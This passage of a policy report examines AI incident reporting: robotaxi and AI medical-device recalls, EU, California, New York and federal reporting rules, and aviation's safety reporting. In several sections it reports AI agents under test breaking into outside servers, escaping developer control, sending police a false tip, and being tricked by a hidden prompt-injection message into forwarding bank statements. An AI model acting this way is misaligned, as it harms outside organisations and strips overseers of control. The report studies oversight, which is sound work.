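The school bus recall was less successful. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report them because nobody was hit. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, three weeks before it filed the recall, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). But most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the update had worked.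 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Installing a software update on every car may not fix a defect the way replacing a faulty bolt usually does, because engineers may have trained or tested the update on too few of the situations that cause the error. Regulators therefore need evidence of how the cars behave after an update, as well as proof that the company installed it. NHTSA can demand this evidence, although its review began almost a year after the update.

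Construction zones have also remained a problem. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's motorways, saying that three of the company's cars had separately entered closed construction zones near Burlingame. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed motorway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. Even so, repeated recalls for similar errors suggest that engineers have been fixing particular situations but not a more general weakness in how the cars recognise closed roads.

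### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices face more checks than cars before sale, but most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product need not use AI, and the manufacturer usually does not have to test the new one on patients. The system therefore relies heavily on finding problems after devices go on sale.

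Manufacturers must tell the FDA when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

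Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched this database with the FDA's records of AI devices. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 devices. Almost two-thirds of the reports concerned two kinds of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone. The researchers warn that this does not mean those products are dangerous, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

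Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some of the difference may come from the glucose monitor, whose users often report problems from home. But location matters more for AI than for most hardware, because a model's error rate can differ between hospitals, and nobody can check for that without knowing where the problems occurred.

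The reports also contain little information about cause. MAUDE sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Two of the 943 were deaths, and according to both reports, the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer recorded an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues regard this as a misclassification, but the manufacturer was arguably right to report it, because the FDA's rules count user error among the possible causes of a reportable event and the analyst was part of the service that failed the patient. Researchers cannot easily use the form to separate the analyst's error from the software's.

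#### Errors that look like clinical judgement

Many AI errors can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is clearly wrong, since it has produced 70 false alarms instead of about 20. But if each doctor sees only one of those patients, none of them has a malfunction to report.

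The triage tool has the same problem. When it ranks a heart attack too low, staff may think any nurse could have made the same mistake. If the tool is bad enough for staff to notice, they may stop looking at its rankings, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to report a tool for being useless. They propose quarterly updates from manufacturers on changes in a device's training data and conditions of use, along with checks on whether it treats similar patients alike. This is closer to drug-safety monitoring, which looks for patterns across many patients.

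Individual reports remain useful when a device fails in an obvious way. The database held only two reports on one remote patient-monitoring system, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which is reason enough to investigate.

#### A count without a denominator

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the device's first three years on the market. The seller added AI in 2021, and by late 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least ten people were injured, and two who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the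 AI or the system caused any injury.

The FDA received roughly nine times as many reports a year after the change as before it. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per use did not change. Publicity about AI could also have made people more willing to report. MAUDE does not record how often devices are used, so its data cannot show why reports increased. A sharp rise like this one can justify an investigation, but it is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

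It is also hard to tell how many reports concern the AI. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others might describe a broken cable, or an AI error that the person reporting did not recognise as one. Other countries' data is even more limited. Ong, Kale and colleagues looked at 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI (*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

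### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls are a better-documented sign of a problem than reports, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

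About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which somewhat exaggerates the difference. But the researchers also accounted for each device's age, and estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year in the next two. The early concentration therefore seems real, which suggests that better testing could have found some of the problems.

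Two studies examined whether clinically tested devices are recalled less often. Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those without. The link weakened considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, such as whether the software came with its own hardware. Devices whose records did not show whether a study existed then had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52. Clinical testing probably helps, but these figures do not prove it. Having hardware was the strongest predictor of recall in their model,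 so some recalls of "AI devices" may have had little to do with AI.

The recorded causes of AI device recalls only partly explain what went wrong. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 recalls of AI devices with about 43,000 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Manufacturers blamed software design for 42% of the AI recalls and 7% of the others. They were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls, compared with 9% of the others. The 42 causes in the FDA's records include storage, packaging and wrong expiry dates, but none mentions training data or a change in the patients. A recall of a model trained on data from the wrong patients would probably be recorded under "software design", the same category as an ordinary programming error.

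Manufacturers blamed users for only two of the 162 recalls. Ren and colleagues found problems with how people used the device in 12 of the 43 recalled devices they studied, more than any other kind of problem. The two counts measure different things, but they would be consistent if confusing designs cause user errors and manufacturers then recall the product to change the design.

All these studies miss corrections that a company did not label as a recall, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A manufacturer that quietly improves its software therefore has fewer recorded problems than one that announces the same change. This matters because software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

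### Approving changes in advance

Medical AI devices need updates partly because hospitals change. A new scanner, for example, may produce slightly different images. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) notes that even slight variations can make a deep learning model perform worse, whereas a radiologist would adapt. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needs a new application, manufacturers have a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

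Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each intended change, its possible risks and how the manufacturer will test the result. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The triage firm might get permission to retrain its tool on records from new hospitals, as long as each version still misses fewer than one heart attack in 200 on a fixed set of test cases.

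This is the best solution so far to the problem that an approval covers only one version of a product. It works when the manufacturer controls the model and knows what it wants to change. The triage firm rents its language model, so it could not describe in advance what a new version will do differently. It could promise to repeat its tests whenever the developer releases a new version, but it might have to pay the developer to keep the old one running until the tests are finished.

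### Why the rules worked better on the roads

In both sectors, the law already assigned responsibility. NHTSA knew which companies had to report a crash, and it could make Waymo explain an update that seemed to have failed. The FDA knows who makes each device and can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to start one. But regulators still need staff who understand the technology. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left during the government's staff cuts in early 2025, and former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

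The main difference between the sectors is how easily people can see an error. Anyone can tell that a car has hit a pedestrian or driven past a stopped school bus, even if nobody knows why, but a wrong diagnosis may look like bad luck or a difficult case. The FDA's forms make this worse, but better forms alone would not solve the problem, because the person filling one in often cannot know that an error occurred.

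Both sectors lack figures on how much the systems are used, which is a much easier problem to correct. Robotaxi firms know their mileage, and many device manufacturers could count how often people use their software. A regulator could require both figures as part of ordinary reporting.

### General-purpose AI

Some of this carries over easily to general-purpose AI. A small number of companies develop the most widely used models, so a regulator could name them in an order, as NHTSA does. Developers that host their own models can also count requests, which would supply the missing usage figures. The school bus recall suggests that somebody should check whether a fix has worked, but no safety regulator had that job when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

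Whether the reporting rules would work depends on what the AI does. An agent that deletes a database or enters another company's computers causes a definite event, like a crash, so a rule could require a report before anyone knows the cause. But the agent incidents of 2026 show that developers may take weeks to notice such events, whereas a robotaxi company usually knows about a serious crash within hours. Bad advice from a chatbot is more like a wrong diagnosis. The developer knows how many conversations took place but often cannot tell how many were about chest pain, for example, or what happened to the people who asked.

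*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends collecting reports of harm from the most capable general-purpose models and passing them to existing regulators, which may be able to act without new AI-specific powers. It adds that reviewing the regulators' existing powers could also reveal gaps. This approach seems sensible for the triage tool, since a medical regulator would know how to handle a report about it. It is less promising for a general chatbot, because American law generally treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The manufacturer may have to notify the FDA if the triage tool tells a nurse that a heart attack can wait, but a chatbot's developer probably does not have to if the chatbot tells the same patient to stay at home.

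## Which AI failures must be reported

Legislators in Europe and America have recently written reporting rules specifically for AI, and an event that must be reported under one rule may not have to be reported under another. For example, if a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home and the person dies, EU law may require the developer to report the death, but American medical-device rules probably do not apply.

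The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these rules because OpenAI's models entered another company's servers and copied private code but injured nobody.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Shared vocabulary, no duty | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | None | Probably |
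| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Binding, but probably without practical effect before December 2027 | A high-risk system leads to one of four listed harms | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | One of the most capable general-purpose models leads to one of the same four harms | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Probably |
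| California's SB 53 | Binding | One of four critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same four incidents as in California | 72 hours | Presumably not |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | A control incident or near miss | None | Yes |
| Moran bill in the US House | Proposed | Dangerous behaviour or abilities in models the government selects | 7 days | Probably |

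### High-risk systems in the EU

The OECD and the EU both define AI incidents by the harm they cause. Under the OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system must lead directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm need not be severe. The Hugging Face breach probably qualifies, because "development" includes testing and the definition mentions breaches of intellectual property law.

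The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but a higher threshold. An incident counts if it leads to death, serious harm to a person's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights also counts.

The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers systems that only give advice. If a nurse follows the triage tool's ranking and a patient dies as a result, the tool has indirectly led to the death, even though the nurse made the decision. The word "irreversible" excludes many failures. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for two days before engineers restored it, the blackout would not be reportable by itself, but any deaths it caused would be.

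Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the national authorities as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they can wait at most 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. They can send an incomplete report first. The period can also start when the deployer learns of the incident, so if a hospital is slow to tell its supplier, the supplier may have less time to report.

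If the triage tool is a medical device, the patient's death does not fall under Article 73. For such devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, while deaths and injuries are covered by the reporting rules for medical devices. The Hugging Face breach does not fall under Article 73 either, because OpenAI was testing models internally and had not put a high-risk system on the market.

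Article 73 may not apply to anyone yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. A provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until the rules defining that category apply. This reading seems more likely than the alternative, in which a recruitment tool, for example, is already high-risk and only its safety requirements are on hold. Under that alternative, providers would have to report failures of systems that do not yet have to meet any standard under the Act.

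The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A final version may differ.

National authorities must pass every report on to the Commission. The omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so reports about those systems would presumably go directly to the AI Office.

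### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This rule could cover the chatbot's bad medical advice, because the patient's death would be an indirect result of what the model wrote, but the developer would first have to learn of the death.

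The code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. A developer that follows the code reports a disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before its release.

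OpenAI met even the shortest of these deadlines, at least informally. It went public a day after connecting its models with the breach. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary.

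OpenAI also filed a serious incident report, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), writing for a firm that sells AI compliance training, suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report.

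A company that follows the code should report a cyberattack like the one OpenAI's models carried out, because the code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that does not follow the code could argue that the Act does not require a report, since the Act's own list has no such category. The attack injured nobody and did no known irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, so under the Act it would have to count as serious harm to property or as a violation of fundamental-rights law, for example because personal data leaked. Harm to property is debatable because copying code leaves the original in place, although someone also had to secure 41 compromised servers.

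OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Companies that misjudge this could be fined since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began.

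### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four critical safety incidents:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
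- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

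The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The breach came close in several ways. The models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, conduct the law describes under catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of the models, but nobody was injured.

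The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm. OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for tests, because its test measured hacking and was not designed to bring out deception. But a model that escapes through a technical weakness has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the state would also have had to find a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It probably made no difference that the models were still in testing. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, but it does not use that word in its definition of a critical safety incident. The state's reporting form must also cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The loss-of-control clause did not apply because no one was injured.

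Legislators added that condition late. In 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a California Senate press release listed "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control among the incidents companies would have to report. A later California Legislature analysis describes amendments that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, those amendments added the words "death or bodily injury". Without those words, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach as a loss of control. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier and broader SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

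New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so it would presumably exclude the breach too. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Federal guidance and bills

Federal agencies have focused on what the AI did. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The controls can be explicit or implicit, and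 include anything meant to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An incident need not cause harm to count as a control incident, and Hoefer points out that it need not affect anyone outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach qualifies because OpenAI had not asked its models to attack another company. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies intend the guidance particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, so they had tests like OpenAI's in mind. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI.) Under the guidance, developers should share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, but they have no deadline and face no penalty if they decline.

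The word "uninstructed" excludes attacks. If a hidden message tricks an email agent into forwarding someone's bank statements, the attacker has instructed the agent, so the guidance does not treat the attack as the cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion is useful to researchers who want to know when agents exceed their instructions without outside help, but less useful to the victims of such attacks.

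Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make some reporting compulsory. Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Department would choose which models the bill covers, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Moran's announcement, reprinted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists attempts to evade human oversight as dangerous activity, which would probably cover the breach. The bill also covers evidence of certain abilities, such as speeding up the development of more powerful AI by itself, so a developer might have to report a model that has not yet done anything wrong.

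Other proposals are less specific about accidents. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would also require incident reports (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A Senate bill would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*). It mainly addresses model theft and tampering, and less the harm the models cause to others. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and according to Hoefer, it has put an official in charge of designing a process for this.

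### Harm done or danger shown

The definitions lead to very different results, even for quite simple cases.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California's critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice keeps a heart attack patient at home, and the patient dies | Yes | No | No |
| An agent under test sends the police a false murder tip | Probably not | No | Probably |
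| A hidden message tricks an agent into forwarding bank statements | Possibly, under data-protection law | No | No |
| Models under test break into Hugging Face | Disputed | No | Yes |

A rule based on harm is the easiest to apply, because people can usually agree on whether someone has died. It also covers familiar failures from which researchers learn nothing new about AI. But whether a loss of control injures anyone depends largely on where the agent ends up. OpenAI's agents got into a company that hosts software. The same behaviour on a hospital's servers might have delayed treatment, and California would then have required a report. A developer could repeatedly lose control of its models without having to tell the state, as long as nobody got hurt.

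A rule based on danger can give an earlier warning, but it requires more judgement. A developer has to decide whether an action was "significant" or a risk "materially increased", often before it understands what happened. The developer also has a reason to decide that nothing significant happened. Clear examples in the rule, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, would help.

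Legislators also have to decide whether reporting should depend on severity or novelty. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion measure severity. The deception clause in SB 53 is closer to a test of novelty, because it covers behaviour that would change what experts believe about a model even if it did no damage. A severity threshold as high as California's would have missed nearly everything known about uninstructed agents in 2026. A novelty test would miss the triage tool's errors, which kill patients in familiar ways. It also becomes weaker as people get used to a problem, because a developer may regard the tenth agent to escape a test environment as routine even though the first was news.

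A reporting rule could use more than one trigger. It could require a report of any death or serious injury, regardless of cause, and of any unauthorised action an agent takes on an outside system, even if it does no damage. The first trigger would cover the case of the chatbot's patient, and the second would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the false tip.

### Incidents during testing

A reasonable argument for exempting tests is that developers run them partly to provoke bad behaviour, and a company might test less if it had to report every instance it found. When a model tries to deceive its developer in an experiment about deception, that is a research result and doesn't need to be reported to an emergency office within 15 days.

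SB 53 handles deception during testing quite well, exempting it only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Deception that turns up unexpectedly in another test can still count as a reportable incident. A blanket exemption for testing would be far worse, because all the agent incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic that led to this debate happened during tests.

A more sensible test would be whether the model's actions reached a real outside system. NHTSA already draws this line for prototype cars, which its order covers on public roads but not on a private test track. Similarly, a developer would not have to report a model that broke out of one simulated computer into another, but would have to report one that reached someone else's computer. The developer may not know that this has happened, as when Anthropic believed its tests were offline, so there is a case for requiring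 developers to check their connections and logs.

### Too many reports or too few

Under-reporting is the more obvious problem. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, according to the Mitiga executive, who counts more than 80 in all. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. The executive's company sells security services and the larger figure is a personal tally, but even 30 cases is a lot, given that California's rules may not have required a report on any of them. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Unless companies report voluntarily, the first summary could omit most of the incidents from 2026.

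A company's failure to report an incident can also affect other companies. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident because no law clearly required it to, Anthropic might never have searched its own records, and the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered might still not know. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also consider how the state should sort the reports.

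Reports become difficult to sort if the definition of a reportable failure is too broad. If a near-miss rule had required a report on 1% of the 141,006 test sessions that Anthropic searched, the government would have received about 1,400 reports from one company. At an hour each, one official would need 35 working weeks to read them and could easily overlook the three real intrusions. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff must check large numbers of automated alerts.

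Longer deadlines for less serious incidents can reduce the burden of reporting. Just as NHTSA allows more time for minor crashes, an AI regulator could ask for reports of intrusions within days and a quarterly summary of near misses, with totals by type. The EU code already lets a developer report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

Shorter deadlines would reduce delays less than they seem to, because the period normally starts when someone discovers the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, so a 15-day limit would have cut the twelve-week delay by about two weeks. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a seven-day one by two days. In both cases most of the delay came before discovery, so a duty to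 look for incidents would have made a bigger difference.

Monitoring software also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, which could help if the law's definition of these incidents covered more of what people see.

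### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The monitoring duty is the most valuable part of the proposal, given how long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed.

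OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach meets both conditions, and Anthropic's three intrusions and the Medicare breach probably do too. The false police tip and the visa applications meet neither, because the models used ordinary web forms and obtained no confidential information. An agent that deleted another company's data without reading it might not count either. The proposal covers the kind of incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI but would leave out many other ways an agent can cause trouble outside a test.

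Still, the word "could" improves on the present law, because a developer would have to report an incident even if nobody was injured and no theft succeeded. California could keep that word and drop the requirement about confidential information, so that the law covers any uninstructed action that gets past an outside organisation's security, whatever the agent does once inside. Covering the web forms would require a further clause about unauthorised submissions to public authorities.

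OpenAI made its request on 21 August, ten days before the end of California's legislative session. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), but none appears to have amended SB 53. Starting by 1 January 2027, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend whether to update them. The review does not have to consider "critical safety incident", the definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach.

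## Near misses, protected reporting and independent investigation

A legal duty to report a failure is hard to enforce when nobody outside the company can see the failure. Aviation has long had this problem with pilots, who can often keep quiet about mistakes that did no damage. American authorities dealt with it partly by giving pilots an incentive to report them.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

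On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

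The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the next year and asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send NASA a confidential report of anything that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and add reports to a public database. They also alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish lessons in a free bulletin called CALLBACK.

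In return, the person who reports gets limited immunity. The FAA cannot normally use the report as evidence against them. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

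CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, describes a typical case. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of restricted airspace, and Accascina took what he heard as permission to enter. The aircraft clipped a corner of the airspace and nothing happened. Radar could show that the aircraft was in the wrong place but not what the pilot had heard.

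ASRS has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and NASA does not verify their accounts. The system has also been hard to copy. The US railway regulator started a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

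A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can demand records and examine wreckage, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. American courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its staff collect. The NTSB lets the manufacturer and the airline take part in an investigation because they know the aircraft best and want early access to the findings. This makes companies more willing to cooperate but also gives them a chance to influence an inquiry into their own conduct. The FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations but may reject them.

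The NTSB already investigates some AI accidents, including the Uber crash of 2018. No agency has a similar role for AI outside transport.

### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices.

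| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders, to a company, a government body or another organisation | Aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger got | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
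| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public lessons |

A reporting system's purpose limits most of the other choices about its design. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer information. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need several systems, for example a voluntary one for learning and another that lets citizens' complaints lead to an audit. Regulators usually run mandatory systems. A body that cannot punish anyone is better placed to run a voluntary one and has less reason to discourage reports that might embarrass the regulator.

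Near misses are useful mainly because they are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If a triage tool sometimes ranks heart attacks too low and nurses catch nine in ten of these errors, the hospital will have nine near misses for every patient harmed. If it records only injuries, it loses 90% of its evidence about these errors. Wei and Heim found broad agreement in the research that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

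Mandatory reporting rules need precise definitions. After American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. These are among the few figures in Wei and Heim's study that measure whether reporting reduces harm. They studied only the United States and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

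They also doubt that ASRS is the right model for AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and AI's harms occur in many sectors at once. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes work through trade unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. Collaboration between regulator and industry helped in aviation, but it could leave an AI regulator too close to the companies it oversees.

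#### Combining kinds of reports

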